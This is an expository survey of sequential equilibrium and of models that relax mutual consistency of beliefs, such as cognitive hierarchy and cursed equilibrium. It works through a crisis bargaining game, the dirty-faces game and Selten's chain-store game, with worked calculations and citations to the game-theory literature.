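# Relaxing mutual consistency of beliefs in sequential equilibrium: theory and laboratory evidence from multi-stage games of incomplete information

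## Sequential equilibrium and the beliefs it requires

Sequential equilibrium is a solution concept in game theory, a rule for predicting how people will act when each person's outcome depends on what the others do. David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced it in 1982 for games with several moves in which some players know things that others do not. Examples include signalling, bargaining over time, building a reputation and cheap talk (messages that do not directly affect payoffs). Economists usually analyse these games by looking for a sequential equilibrium or its close relative, perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

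Sequential equilibrium makes strong assumptions about players' beliefs. Each player knows how every type of opponent would act in every circumstance, draws the right conclusions from what she sees her opponents do, and then chooses her best action. Laboratory subjects often behave otherwise. Lin and Palfrey (2024) recount how researchers have responded with models that relax mutual consistency, the requirement that each player's expectations about the others match what they actually do.

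Sequential equilibrium addresses a defect in Nash equilibrium, which requires each player's strategy to be a best reply to the others' strategies but does not restrict plans for situations that never arise. An established firm can keep a rival out of its market by planning a ruinous price war, even if it would never carry out the plan, because it does not have to act while the rival stays out. Reinhard Selten's subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such plans by requiring a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that could stand alone as a game. This does not help when a player has to move without knowing what happened before, because the rest of the game then has no single starting point. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, instead required every decision to be part of an optimal strategy for the remainder of the game. The optimal strategy depends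 on what has already happened, so the analyst has to specify what each player believes about the past wherever she might have to move, including at points that equilibrium play never reaches.

### A game of threats

In *A Note on Cursed Sequential Equilibrium and Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2023) solve a small crisis bargaining game. Player 1 is strong or weak with equal probability, and only he learns which. In stage 1 he either threatens player 2 or keeps the status quo, which ends the game. After a threat, player 2 either concedes, which also ends the game, or escalates. If she escalates, player 1 either attacks or backs down.

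| How the game ends | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, then concession | 1 | −1 |
| Threat, escalation, player 1 backs down | −1 | 1 |
| Threat, escalation, strong player 1 attacks | 2 | −2 |
| Threat, escalation, weak player 1 attacks | −2 | 2 |

Player 1's strength is his *type*, the private information that a player receives at the start. The even odds, which both players know, are the *prior*. This is a *multi-stage game of incomplete information*, in which everyone sees the actions after each stage and only the types stay hidden. On her turn, a player therefore knows only her own type and the past actions. Positions that share both look the same to her and form an *information set*. Player 1 has four information sets, because he may be strong or weak both at the start and after an escalation, and each contains one position. Player 2 has one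 information set, which comes after a threat and contains two positions, one where her opponent is strong and one where he is weak.

A *behaviour strategy* gives the probability of each action at each of a player's information sets. A *belief system* gives, for each information set, the probability of each position in it. In the crisis game, the only belief that matters is the probability player 2 assigns to facing a strong opponent after she has seen a threat. An *assessment* combines a strategy for every player with a belief system, and a sequential equilibrium is an assessment rather than just a set of strategies.

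The solution works backward from player 1's choice after an escalation. Backing down gives him −1, while attacking gives him 2 if he is strong and −2 if he is weak, so he attacks if he is strong and backs down if he is weak. A strong player 1 therefore always threatens in stage 1, because a threat gives him 1 if player 2 concedes and 2 if she escalates, while the status quo gives him 0.

Now let μ be player 2's belief, after a threat, that player 1 is strong. Escalating brings her −2 against a strong opponent and 1 against a weak one, so she expects

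−2μ + (1 − μ) = 1 − 3μ.

Conceding gives her −1 for certain. She prefers to escalate if μ is below 2/3 and to concede if it is above 2/3, and she is indifferent at 2/3.

Her belief depends in turn on how often a weak player 1 threatens. Call that probability p. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

μ = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × p) = 1 / (1 + p).

If a weak player 1 always threatened, μ would be 1/2 and player 2 would escalate, so player 1 would do better by keeping the status quo. If he never threatened, a threat would prove strength and player 2 would concede, so he could get 1 by threatening. In equilibrium he therefore threatens some of the time, which he will do only if he is indifferent. When player 2 escalates with probability e, a threat gives the weak player 1 an expected payoff of (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e, which equals the status quo payoff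 of 0 when e = 1/2. Player 2 will mix only if μ = 2/3, and 1/(1 + p) = 2/3 gives p = 1/2.

So the game has exactly one sequential equilibrium. The strong type always threatens, and attacks if player 2 escalates. The weak type threatens half the time and backs down if player 2 escalates. After a threat, player 2 believes that her opponent is strong with probability 2/3, and she escalates half the time. The strong type's expected payoff is 1.5 and the weak type's is 0. Player 2's expected payoff is −1 after a threat, which she faces in three games out of four, and −3/4 overall.

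Each side's mixing probability depends on the other side's payoffs. The weak type bluffs half the time because that rate leaves player 2 indifferent, and player 2 escalates half the time because that leaves the weak type indifferent. If player 2 thought that weak opponents bluffed 40% of the time, her posterior that a threatening opponent is strong would be 1/1.4, or about 0.71, and she would concede to every threat. If she thought they bluffed 60% of the time, it would be 1/1.6, or about 0.63, and she would escalate against every one. A modest error about what the opponent does can therefore move her behaviour from one extreme to the other, so it is a strong assumption in games of this sort that players predict each other correctly.

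### Sequential rationality and Kreps–Wilson consistency

The argument above used two conditions, which the general definition states for any finite game in which players remember what they knew and did. Write σ for the strategies of all players and μ for the belief system. At an information set I, player i's expected payoff is

U_i(σ | I, μ) = Σ_x μ(x) Σ_z P(z | x, σ) u_i(z),

where x runs over the positions in I, z over the possible endings of the game, and P(z | x, σ) is the chance of ending at z if play continues from x according to σ. The assessment (σ, μ) satisfies *sequential rationality* if, at every information set of every player i, no other strategy for i yields a higher U_i while the others keep to σ.

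Sequential rationality requires a player's whole remaining plan to be optimal, not only the next action. Bonanno's (2015) textbook *Game Theory* has an exercise in which one player moves twice. Each of his two choices is optimal given the other, but changing both raises his payoff from 0 to 1, so the assessment is not sequentially rational.

The other condition concerns where μ comes from. At information sets that play reaches with positive probability, Bayes' rule determines μ, as it did for player 2. At other information sets, it gives no value. Suppose, for illustration, that both types of player 1 in the crisis game always leave the status quo alone. (This is not an equilibrium, since the strong type would gain by threatening.) If player 2 then faces a threat, the formula for her belief gives (½ × 0) / (½ × 0 + ½ × 0), or 0/0, which is undefined. Her information set is *off-path*, meaning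 that it is reached with probability zero if everyone follows the strategies in question. Her choice there still matters, because it determines whether threatening is worthwhile for player 1.

Kreps and Wilson's answer was to let every player make small mistakes. Say that the strong type threatens by accident with a tiny probability ε and the weak type with probability kε. Now a threat can happen, and Bayes' rule gives

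μ = ½ε / (½ε + ½kε) = 1 / (1 + k),

which stays the same however small ε becomes. If the two types are equally prone to the mistake, player 2 should think strength and weakness equally likely. If the weak type errs twice as often, she should put 1/3 on strength. If the weak type's mistakes are of a smaller order, say ε², her belief tends to certainty that her opponent is strong as ε shrinks.

An assessment (σ, μ) satisfies *Kreps–Wilson consistency* if there is a sequence of strategy profiles σ¹, σ², σ³, …, each giving every action positive probability, such that σⁿ converges to σ and the beliefs μⁿ that Bayes' rule derives from σⁿ converge to μ. A *sequential equilibrium* is an assessment that is both consistent and sequentially rational.

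In the example just given, the condition excludes nothing, since suitable mistakes will support any belief from 0 to 1. It is more restrictive in other games. Bonanno's textbook describes a game in which player 1 chooses a, b or c. After a, player 3 moves; after b, player 2 chooses d or e and then player 3 moves; after c, player 3 never moves. When player 3 moves, she cannot tell whether the route was a, b followed by d, or b followed by e. If player 1's strategy is c and player 2's is d, player 3's information set is off-path. If off-path beliefs were unrestricted, she could be certain that the route was b followed by e. That belief conflicts with player 2's strategy, which is to choose d for sure.

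Small mistakes rule out any belief that puts weight on b followed by e. Let player 1 choose a with probability 3/n and b with probability 5/n, and let player 2 choose e with probability 1/n. The routes a, b without e, and b followed by e then have probabilities 3/n, (5/n)(1 − 1/n) and 5/n², which add up to 8/n. Dividing by the total and letting n grow gives beliefs of 3/8, 5/8 and 0. Other mistakes by player 1 would change the split between a and b, but no sequence leaves weight on b followed by e, because its share never exceeds player 2's chance of choosing e, which goes to zero.

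Kreps and Wilson proved that every finite game has at least one sequential equilibrium and that every sequential equilibrium is subgame-perfect. *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (2025) points out that because Kreps and Wilson's definition does not say how to construct a sequential equilibrium, they had to derive its existence from the existence of perfect equilibrium, an earlier concept of Selten's that also uses small mistakes.

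The consistency condition has never been as well accepted as the rationality condition. It is laborious to check, because showing that an assessment fails it requires an argument about all possible sequences, though a single suitable sequence is enough to show that an assessment meets it. Its meaning is also open to dispute. Kreps and Wilson admitted to "some doubts of our own" about the right definition. They had offered the interpretation that a player who reaches an unexpected point in the game can always explain it by a single alternative strategy profile and apply Bayes' rule to that profile. *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (Kreps and Ramey, 1987) disproved this with a game in which every sequential equilibrium violates the property.

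Perfect Bayesian equilibrium keeps sequential rationality but drops the sequences of mistakes and places conditions directly on how players update, such as requiring that they use Bayes' rule wherever possible and that beliefs about one player's type do not depend on what another player does. Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, notes that applied researchers favour it because it is easier to use and works in games with infinitely many actions, where sequential equilibrium is undefined, but that many articles do not make clear which conditions they impose. The loosest version, weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, allows any off-path belief. These differences do not affect the crisis game, because a strong player 1 gains by threatening no matter what player 2 does, so play always reaches player 2's information set with positive probability and Bayes' rule determines her beliefs.

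### Two kinds of consistency

Kreps–Wilson consistency, which is easily confused with mutual consistency, requires only that beliefs about past play be ones that Bayes' rule, or the limit of Bayes' rule, could produce from the given strategies. It does not restrict where the strategies come from or require that anyone expect them.

The definition of sequential equilibrium assumes mutual consistency without stating it as a separate condition. Bonanno (2010), in *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, interprets both parts of an assessment as beliefs. The belief system μ gives a player's beliefs about past moves, while the strategy profile σ gives her initial beliefs and her beliefs about future moves. But σ also describes what the players do, so in the formula for U_i it stands for both the others' actual behaviour and player i's expectation of it.

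Let σ̂ⁱ be the strategies that player i expects the others to use. Mutual consistency requires σ̂ⁱ to agree with the actual strategies σ for every player i, so everyone's expectations are correct and any two players expect the same of a third.

Either kind of consistency can fail while the other holds. Suppose player 2 in the crisis game is convinced that weak opponents always threaten. She correctly applies Bayes' rule and concludes that, after a threat, the probability that her opponent is strong is still 1/2. She escalates, expecting −1/2 rather than the −1 from conceding. Her belief is consistent with the strategies she assumes, and her action is optimal given that belief. But if weak opponents in fact threaten only half the time, the true probability is 2/3, and her only mistake is about how the other side plays. The reverse can happen in Bonanno's three-player example. Everyone correctly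 expects player 1 to choose c and player 2 to be ready to choose d, but player 3 would still hold an absurd belief if she ever had to move.

The case for assuming mutual consistency depends on whether clever reasoning or long experience would correct a player 2 who has mistaken beliefs.

### Three requirements, relaxed one at a time

In games without private information or successive moves, theorists commonly define equilibrium by two conditions. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong say players are in equilibrium when they are rational and accurately predict one another's strategies. *M Equilibrium* (2018) calls these conditions "no mistakes" and "no surprises".

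When players hold private information and move in turn, a player must form a belief about her opponent's type after predicting strategies and before choosing an action. Player 2 first forecasts how often each type threatens, and mutual consistency applies to this forecast. She then uses Bayesian inference to combine the forecast with the threat she has seen into a probability that her opponent is strong. Kreps–Wilson consistency extends this inference to off-path events. Finally, she best responds by choosing the action with the highest expected payoff given that probability and her forecast of stage 3.

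Agent quantal response equilibrium (AQRE) relaxes best response. Players have correct beliefs about each other's behaviour, including its noise, and choose better actions more often, but not always. If player 2 correctly believes that weak opponents threaten a quarter of the time, her posterior that an opponent who threatens is strong is 1/1.25 = 0.8. If she also expects strong opponents to attack and weak ones to back down, her expected payoff is −1.4 from escalating and −1 from conceding. Under AQRE she still escalates sometimes, but would do so less often if the gap were wider.

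Dynamic cognitive hierarchy (DCH) relaxes mutual consistency. Each player starts from the belief that the others reason through fewer steps than she does, and updates by Bayes' rule. *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (2022) presents replacing mutually consistent beliefs with these level-dependent ones as the only difference from the standard equilibrium model.

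Cursed sequential equilibrium (CSE) is the usual example of a model that relaxes Bayesian inference, since its players learn too little about types from actions, but one could equally say that it relaxes the correct prediction of strategies. As Fong and colleagues explain, a cursed player applies Bayes' rule to a mistaken perception of the others' strategies, in which their actions depend less on their private information than they really do. The label "inference" is still useful because a cursed player can be right about how often threats occur on average and wrong only about which type makes them. In the related sequential cursed equilibrium (SCE), players learn correctly from past actions but mispredict future ones, and the two models give different solutions to the crisis game.

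The distinctions are clear in theory but much harder to see in behaviour. Suppose one player 2 knows that weak opponents threaten half the time but learns nothing from seeing a threat. She keeps her prior of 1/2 and escalates. Another player 2 is sure that weak opponents always threaten, so she updates correctly to 1/2 and also escalates. After every threat, the two hold the same belief about their opponent's strength and take the same action, though the first has failed to update and the second has mispredicted how weak opponents play. A noisy player of the AQRE kind escalates some of the time, as does a player 2 in the sequential equilibrium. Choices alone cannot distinguish the first two players in this game, but asking them beforehand how often weak opponents would threaten could, since the first would answer half the time and the second always.

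## Why theory assumes that players anticipate each other correctly

Economists have defended mutual consistency by arguing that intelligent players might reason their way to correct expectations, know how the others think, or learn from having played before. Theorists have worked out the conditions under which each defence holds, and those conditions are demanding.

### What rationality implies on its own

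In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, Bernheim (1984) asked what players would do if their rationality were *common knowledge* and nothing else restricted their expectations. A rational player, in his sense, assigns probabilities to whatever she is uncertain about, including her opponents' choices, and picks the option with the highest expected payoff. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the players are rational, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A strategy is *rationalizable* if a player can justify it as a best reply to some forecast of her opponent's choice, justify that forecast as the opponent's best reply to some forecast of her choice, and so on, without ever attributing an irrational choice to anyone.

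In the crisis game, rationality determines everything except whether the weak type bluffs and how player 2 responds to a threat. Player 2 would escalate if she expected weak opponents to bluff, and they would bluff if they expected her to concede. She would concede if she expected weak opponents never to bluff, and they would never bluff if they expected her to escalate. Each action in this cycle is a best response to the next, so both actions of the weak type and both of player 2's are rationalizable.

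A weak player 1 who expects player 2 to concede may then meet a player 2 who expects him to bluff. He threatens, she escalates, and he backs down and loses 1. Each chose the best action given a forecast that treated the other as rational, but his forecast was wrong. If both players feel certain of what the other will do, at least one must be wrong, because the game has no equilibrium in which both act predictably.

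Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, developed the same concept independently and paid more attention to games with successive moves. In these games, a player can draw conclusions from a move that surprises her. Theorists later described this reasoning as *strong belief* in rationality, meaning that a player keeps believing her opponents are rational as long as some rational plan could explain what she has seen.

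Strong belief sometimes leads to correct forecasts. Suppose the status quo in the crisis game gave player 1 a payoff of 1.5 instead of 0, whether he is weak or strong. A weak player 1 could get at most 1 from a threat, so he would never make one. A strong player 1 would threaten only if he thought escalation more likely than concession. Player 2 may expect no threats, but if she sees one, she can explain it as rational only if player 1 is strong. She therefore concedes. A strong player 1 who foresees this keeps the status quo, and both players' forecasts are correct.

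Battigalli and Siniscalchi (1999), in *Interactive beliefs, epistemic independence and strong rationalizability*, found that when players see all earlier moves, hold no private information and face no coincidental ties in payoffs, a strong form of rationalizability leads to the same outcomes as solving the game backward from its last move. Outside such games the conclusions are less definite. Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012), in *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, studied what strong belief in rationality implies for behaviour under every specification of the beliefs players might hold, and different specifications can support different behaviour. In the original crisis game, strong belief in rationality has no effect because either type might have a good reason to threaten.

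Another defence of equilibrium is based on convention. Players who can talk beforehand will rely on an agreement only if nobody gains by breaking it, so they should agree on an equilibrium. Even without talking, they may find that an equilibrium stands out. Bernheim doubted that this works in general, and adapted Thomas Schelling's example of two people who must meet in New York without having agreed where. Two natives would go to Grand Central Station and two tourists to the Empire State Building, but if a native has to meet a tourist and each knows the other's habit, no place is obvious. He wrote that whether a player expects her opponent to follow the convention is a question "of psychology, not rationality".

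### Knowing what the others expect

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, asked what players must know for their choices to form a Nash equilibrium. Almost by definition, it is enough that each player is rational and knows her own payoffs and what the others will do. The paper's main theorems concern *conjectures*, the probabilities that each player assigns to the others' actions. If we interpret an equilibrium as a set of conjectures, nobody needs to randomise. A weak player 1 either bluffs or does not, and "half the time" describes player 2's uncertainty about which she will do.

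With two players, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, each other's rationality and each other's conjectures. Neither needs to know that the other knows these things. In the crisis game, suppose that the players make their plans before player 1 learns his type, and that player 2 thinks a weak opponent would bluff with probability 60%. Player 1 knows this and knows that she is rational, so he is sure that she will escalate. She knows that he is sure of it and that he is rational, so she should be certain that a weak opponent would not bluff, which contradicts the 60%. A similar contradiction arises for every figure except 50%.

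With three or more players, the theorem also requires the conjectures to be common knowledge and the players to have a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because they have received different information. Aumann and Brandenburger gave examples showing that both conditions are needed. In one, Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails; she wins if the choices match and he wins if they differ. Matt, who does not affect their payoffs, can take a safe 2 or bet on a match, which pays him 3 if he is right and 0 if he is wrong. In equilibrium a match has probability 1/2, so the bet pays 1.5 on average and Matt takes the safe 2. But if he thinks that their choices are correlated and that a match has probability 3/4, he expects 2.25 from the bet and takes it. He is right that each of the others is equally likely to choose heads or tails, and everyone's rationality and conjectures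 are common knowledge, yet the conjectures are not an equilibrium.

The theorems give conditions that are sufficient but not necessary, since players may also reach an equilibrium by luck. They show how little common knowledge is needed in two-player games, whereas Kreps and Wilson, among others, had written that Nash equilibrium assumes that the strategies are common knowledge. But the theorems replace the assumption that players know what others will do with the assumption that they know what others think, which is hardly easier to satisfy. Aumann and Brandenburger gave the example of a car buyer who knows what the salesman expects of her because she knows the statistics he uses on how customers bargain. They did not want to make too much of this story, and two strangers in a laboratory usually have no such statistics about each other.

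### Learning from experience

In experiments, learning is a more promising justification for assuming that players anticipate each other correctly. Fudenberg and Levine (2009) observe in *Learning and Equilibrium* that play after several rounds is often much closer to equilibrium than play in the first round. Bernheim objected that players who know they will meet again are playing a larger game, in which they need not repeat an equilibrium of the original one. Experimenters usually address this by matching people at random with anonymous opponents from a large population. A player then has no reason to sacrifice payoff now to influence an opponent she will probably not meet again, and she can treat each round as new evidence about how people play.

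Even when players see every choice, learning may not give them correct forecasts. Fudenberg and Levine describe a game in which two players each choose A or B, and each earns 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Each expects the other to choose A and B as often as in the past, a rule called fictitious play. If both start out thinking B somewhat more likely, both choose A. They then think A more likely and both choose B, and so on. In the long run each chooses A half the time, as in one of the game's equilibria, but their choices match in every round and they never earn anything. If players respond to their forecasts with some randomness, learning in games like this one settles near an equilibrium in which their choices differ.

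A more lasting obstacle arises when players move in turn, because they see only the moves that are made. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines an equilibrium that allows for this. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to her beliefs about the others, as in a Nash equilibrium, but her beliefs have to be correct only along the path of play. She can be wrong about what opponents would do elsewhere, and different players can be wrong in different ways.

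A three-player game devised by Fudenberg and Kreps shows how such a mistake can persist. Player 1 chooses whether to stop or continue, and if he continues, player 2 faces the same choice. If both continue, the game ends and all three players get 1. If either stops, player 3 chooses left or right without learning which of them stopped. Left gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 nothing, and right does the reverse.

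Let r be the probability that player 3 would choose right. Stopping gives player 1 an expected payoff of 3(1 − r), which is more than 1 if r is below 2/3. Stopping gives player 2 an expected payoff of 3r, which is more than 1 if r is above 1/3. Every value of r satisfies at least one of these conditions, so if players 1 and 2 agree about r, at least one of them wants to stop. Therefore, no Nash equilibrium has both of them continuing for sure.

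But suppose player 1 is sure that player 3 would choose right, and player 2 is sure that she would choose left. Each expects 0 from stopping, so both continue and get 1. At least one of them is wrong, but because player 3 never moves, neither has seen evidence against his own belief even after ten thousand rounds. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, stress that play may never leave such a position, because the mistaken belief prevents the action that would produce evidence against it.

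Players 1 and 2 can sometimes discover the mistake if they know player 3's payoffs. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) sets her payoff from left to 0 and varies her payoff from right. If right pays her more than 0 no matter who stopped, players 1 and 2 can both work out that she would choose it, and player 2 stops. If right always pays her less than 0, they can work out that she would choose left, and player 1 stops. If right pays her more than 0 after one player stops and less than 0 after the other does, her best choice depends on who she thinks stopped. Players 1 and 2 can then keep disagreeing about what she thinks, and so about what she would choose.

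Two-player games leave less room for mistaken beliefs to affect the outcome. When one person occupies each role throughout, self-confirming equilibria produce the same outcomes as Nash equilibria, though these may not be sequential equilibrium outcomes. For example, a firm that stays out of a market for fear of a price war never learns that the established firm would not have fought one.

Players could correct mistaken beliefs about off-path play by experimenting, that is, by sometimes trying an action they believe to be inferior. The further off the path the mistake lies, the more experimenting they need. Suppose each player who moves in round t experiments with probability 1/t. A player who moves in every round experiments about 14 times on average in the first million rounds, and this average grows without limit because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. If a second player moves only when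 the first experiments, she moves and experiments in round t with probability 1/t². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … approaches about 1.64, so she experiments fewer than two times on average, however many rounds they play. Learning can therefore make beliefs correct near the path but not everywhere, whereas sequential equilibrium requires them to be correct everywhere.

Private information adds another difficulty, because an action need not reveal which type took it. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2002), in *Learning to Play Bayesian Games*, give an example in which players R and C each choose +1 or −1. R's type is +1 with probability 2/3 and −1 with probability 1/3. Her payoff is her action times her type, so she always matches her action to her type. C's payoff is the product of R's type and both actions. Since R's type times her action is always 1, C should choose +1.

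Suppose C knows the probabilities of the types but observes only R's actions, not her types or his own payoffs. He sees +1 in two-thirds of rounds. He may conjecture that R always chooses +1 when her type is −1, and chooses either action with equal probability when her type is +1. This would also produce +1 in two-thirds of rounds (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2), so no observation contradicts it. If he were right, R's type times her action would average −1/3, so he chooses −1 and loses 1 in every round. He never finds out, because he correctly predicts how often R takes each action and is wrong only about how often each type takes it.

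Dekel and colleagues also identify conditions under which such errors cannot last. If players see each other's actions and no player's payoff depends on another player's type, every self-confirming equilibrium uses the same strategies as a Nash equilibrium with the correct prior. The same is true if players see their own payoffs and no two combinations of actions and types give a player the same payoff. The crisis game meets neither condition, since player 2's payoff after an attack depends on her opponent's type, and she gets −1 from conceding to either type.

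How an experimenter assigns types also affects what people can learn in the crisis game. Suppose each player 1 keeps the same type throughout, people see only their own games, and every weak player 1 believes that player 2 would escalate. Then no weak player 1 threatens, so all threats come from strong opponents, and any player 2 who escalates keeps losing 2 and learns to concede. A weak player 1 could now get 1 by threatening, but he stays with the status quo, gets 0 and never sees what would follow a threat. If the experimenter instead drew new types every round, the same person would sometimes be strong, would threaten, and would see player 2 concede.

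### How to explain a surprise

Experience does not correct beliefs about events that never happen, so sequential equilibrium restricts them by Kreps–Wilson consistency, the test based on small mistakes. Pimienta (2009), in *Bayesian and Consistent Assessments*, calls the way it selects beliefs "apparently ad-hoc". His examples show that it forces players to agree. In one, player 1 can go left, go right or stay out. If he goes left or right, player 2 moves without knowing which, and after one of her actions player 3 also moves without knowing. If player 1's strategy is to stay out, going left or right would surprise both of the others, yet consistency requires them to agree on the odds that he went left rather than right. Neither Bayes' rule nor the experience of players who have only ever seen him stay out requires this agreement.

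The dispute over whether consistency is reasonable largely concerns correlation. Kreps and Ramey showed that a single alternative strategy profile cannot always explain a surprise, then considered letting the surprised player spread her belief over several profiles. This solves the problem, but it makes her opponents' strategies correlated in her mind, so what she learns about one affects what she expects of another. Kreps and Ramey argued that once a theory allows some correlation, other kinds may seem just as reasonable, including kinds that Kreps–Wilson consistency forbids.

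Battigalli (1996), in *Strategic Independence and Perfect Bayesian Equilibria*, defended consistency by deriving it from the principle that information about one player's strategy should not affect beliefs about another's, rather than from mistakes, which play no direct part in sequential rationality. Every assessment that satisfies Kreps–Wilson consistency obeys this principle, and the two requirements are equivalent in games where players can always tell who deviated. He rejected the single-profile standard, arguing that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence. But he found Kreps and Ramey's case for expecting correlation off the path "quite convincing" and offered independence only as a benchmark. In a laboratory, a subject who sees one opponent make a baffling move may well suspect that the instructions confused the other opponent too.

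Watson proposes a weaker condition, *plain consistency*, which applied researchers can check more easily. It restricts how a player's beliefs change between two consecutive information sets. If she regards two parts of the strategy profile as independent, and her observations bear on each separately, she must update her beliefs about each separately. She must also use Bayes' rule for a part about which she has observed nothing surprising, even if she has been surprised about the other.

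In his main example, player 1 chooses a test of whether the state is 0 or 1. The two states are equally likely, and player 1 does not know which holds. Player 2 sees the test and its result and decides whether to act. Acting gives her a payoff of 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 0, and player 1 always wants her to act. The best test for him reports 1 whenever the state is 1 and half the time when it is 0. After a report of 1, player 2 believes that the state is 1 with probability 2/3, so acting has an expected payoff of 0 and she is willing to do it. Under weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, however, player 1 may choose a fully accurate test instead, because player 2 would take a switch to the favourable test as proof that the state is 0. That belief is odd because player 1 cannot reveal what he does not know, and plain consistency excludes it.

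These conditions govern how a player revises her expectations, and leave open whether the expectations were right to begin with.

### Too many possible outcomes

If theorists drop mutual consistency and keep only common knowledge of rationality, they can predict little about the crisis game. The share of weak players who bluff can be anything from 0 to 100%, and so can the share of players 2 who escalate. An experiment in which 10% of weak players bluffed and 90% of players 2 escalated would fit as well as one with the percentages reversed. Bernheim himself described the multiplicity of rationalizable strategies as "a rather severe problem". Sequential equilibrium predicts 50% for both, a prediction that data can contradict.

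Self-confirming equilibrium uses what players have observed to restrict their beliefs, so it predicts little about people playing for the first time. To predict their behaviour, a model has to specify which mistakes they make. It can limit the chain of forecasts about forecasts, as cognitive hierarchy models do by ending it with a player who chooses at random. Or it can let players misjudge which types take an action, as cursed players do and as C does in Dekel and colleagues' example.

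## A model in which players think others reason less than they do

In a cognitive hierarchy, each player thinks everyone else reasons through fewer steps than she does, but she otherwise updates her beliefs and chooses as in equilibrium. This matters in the dirty-faces game, where equilibrium requires one player to interpret another's silence. Silence is informative only if the other player would otherwise have spoken.

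### The dirty-faces game

J. E. Littlewood published the original puzzle in 1953, about three ladies with dirty faces in a railway carriage. *Essays in Behavioral Game Theory Solution Concepts* (Lin, 2024) has a two-person version, in which Ann and Bob come home after playing in the park. Each can see the other's face but not their own. Their mother truthfully tells them that at least one of them has a dirty face, and asks both whether their own is dirty. If neither says yes, she asks again, and so on.

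The laboratory version adds payoffs. Each face is dirty with probability d, independently of the other. In each of up to T periods, both players choose at the same time whether to claim that their own face is dirty or wait, and then see each other's choice. The game ends after the first period in which someone claims, or after period T. A player who claims in period t gets δᵗ⁻¹α if her face is dirty and loses δᵗ⁻¹ if it is clean, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. A player who waits in the last period played gets 0. If both faces are clean, there is no announcement and both players know their faces are clean, so the interesting games are those with an announcement.

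A player who knows only the probability d expects dα − (1 − d) from claiming in period 1. This is negative by assumption, so nobody gains by guessing. The ratio ᾱ = dα/(1 − d) is the expected gain from a guess divided by the expected loss, so it lies between 0 and 1. For example, if d is 2/3 and α is 1/4, the expected gain is 1/6 and the expected loss is 1/3, so ᾱ is 1/2.

The equilibrium takes two steps of reasoning. If Ann sees a clean face, the dirty one must be hers, and she claims at once because the reward shrinks with delay. If she sees a dirty face, she learns nothing about her own from the announcement, so she waits. If Bob also waits, she can infer that her face is dirty, because he would have claimed in period 1 if he had seen a clean face. She then claims in period 2.

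Here a player's type is the face she sees. In equilibrium, no private information remains after period 1, and every player who sees a dirty face and reaches period 2 claims then, whatever the values of δ and ᾱ. But Ann can infer from Bob's silence that her face is dirty only if she is certain that he would have claimed in period 1 had he seen a clean face. If he might have waited anyway, his silence makes it more likely that her face is dirty but does not prove it. Many laboratory subjects do not infer from the other player's silence that their own face is dirty.

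### Levels that players learn about

In the level-k model, which Rosemarie Nagel used in 1995 to explain choices in a guessing game, level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players best respond to level 0, level-2 players to level 1, and so on. Researchers applied it almost entirely to games with simultaneous moves. *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form* (Lin and Palfrey, 2024) explains that when players move in turn, a level-2 player may see an action that contradicts her beliefs, because she is certain that her opponent is level 1 and no level-1 player would take that action.

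Reinhard Selten's chain-store game provides an example. A store faces a different potential competitor in each period. If the competitor stays out, she gets 3 and the store gets 10. If she enters, the store either cooperates and each gets 4, or fights and each gets 0. A level-1 store thinks that competitors act at random whatever it does, so it always cooperates. A level-2 competitor who sees the store fight has seen something she thought impossible, so she cannot use Bayes' rule to update her beliefs.

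The dynamic cognitive hierarchy avoids this by letting players believe in a mixture of levels. Chance gives each player a level, independently of her type and of the other players' levels, with probabilities p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, all of them positive. Level-0 players choose each available action with equal probability at every information set. A player of level k, where k is at least 1, thinks that every other player has a lower level, and assigns to each level j below k the probability

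p_j / (p₀ + p₁ + … + p_{k−1}).

A player knows how common the lower levels are relative to each other, but wrongly believes that nobody else is at her level or above. *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* defends this assumption by citing evidence that people are overconfident in many areas.

Applications often assume the levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1.5, which Camerer, Ho and Chong found plausible for many games. This distribution puts about 22% of players at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2, 13% at level 3 and the rest higher. A level-1 player thinks everyone else chooses at random, a level-2 player thinks 40% do, and a level-3 player thinks 28% do. The believed share approaches the true 22% at very high levels.

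As the game proceeds, a player uses Bayes' rule to update her beliefs about the others' types and levels together, because what an action reveals about a player's type can depend on that player's level. At each information set, she chooses the action with the highest expected payoff over the rest of the game, correctly foreseeing how her beliefs will change with what she sees. The theorist can solve for one level at a time, starting with level 1, because each level's strategy depends only on those of lower levels. In an equilibrium, by contrast, every strategy depends on every other, so the theorist has to find them all at once. Indifferent players randomise evenly, so each game has exactly one solution.

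In the chain-store game, Lin and Palfrey suppose that 10% of players are level 0, 15% level 1, 60% level 2 and 15% level 3. A level-2 competitor initially thinks the store plays at random with probability 0.4. Entering gives her 2 on average against a random store and 4 against a level-1 store, so she expects 3.2 and enters. If she has seen the store fight even once, she is certain it plays at random, expects only 2 from entering, and stays out.

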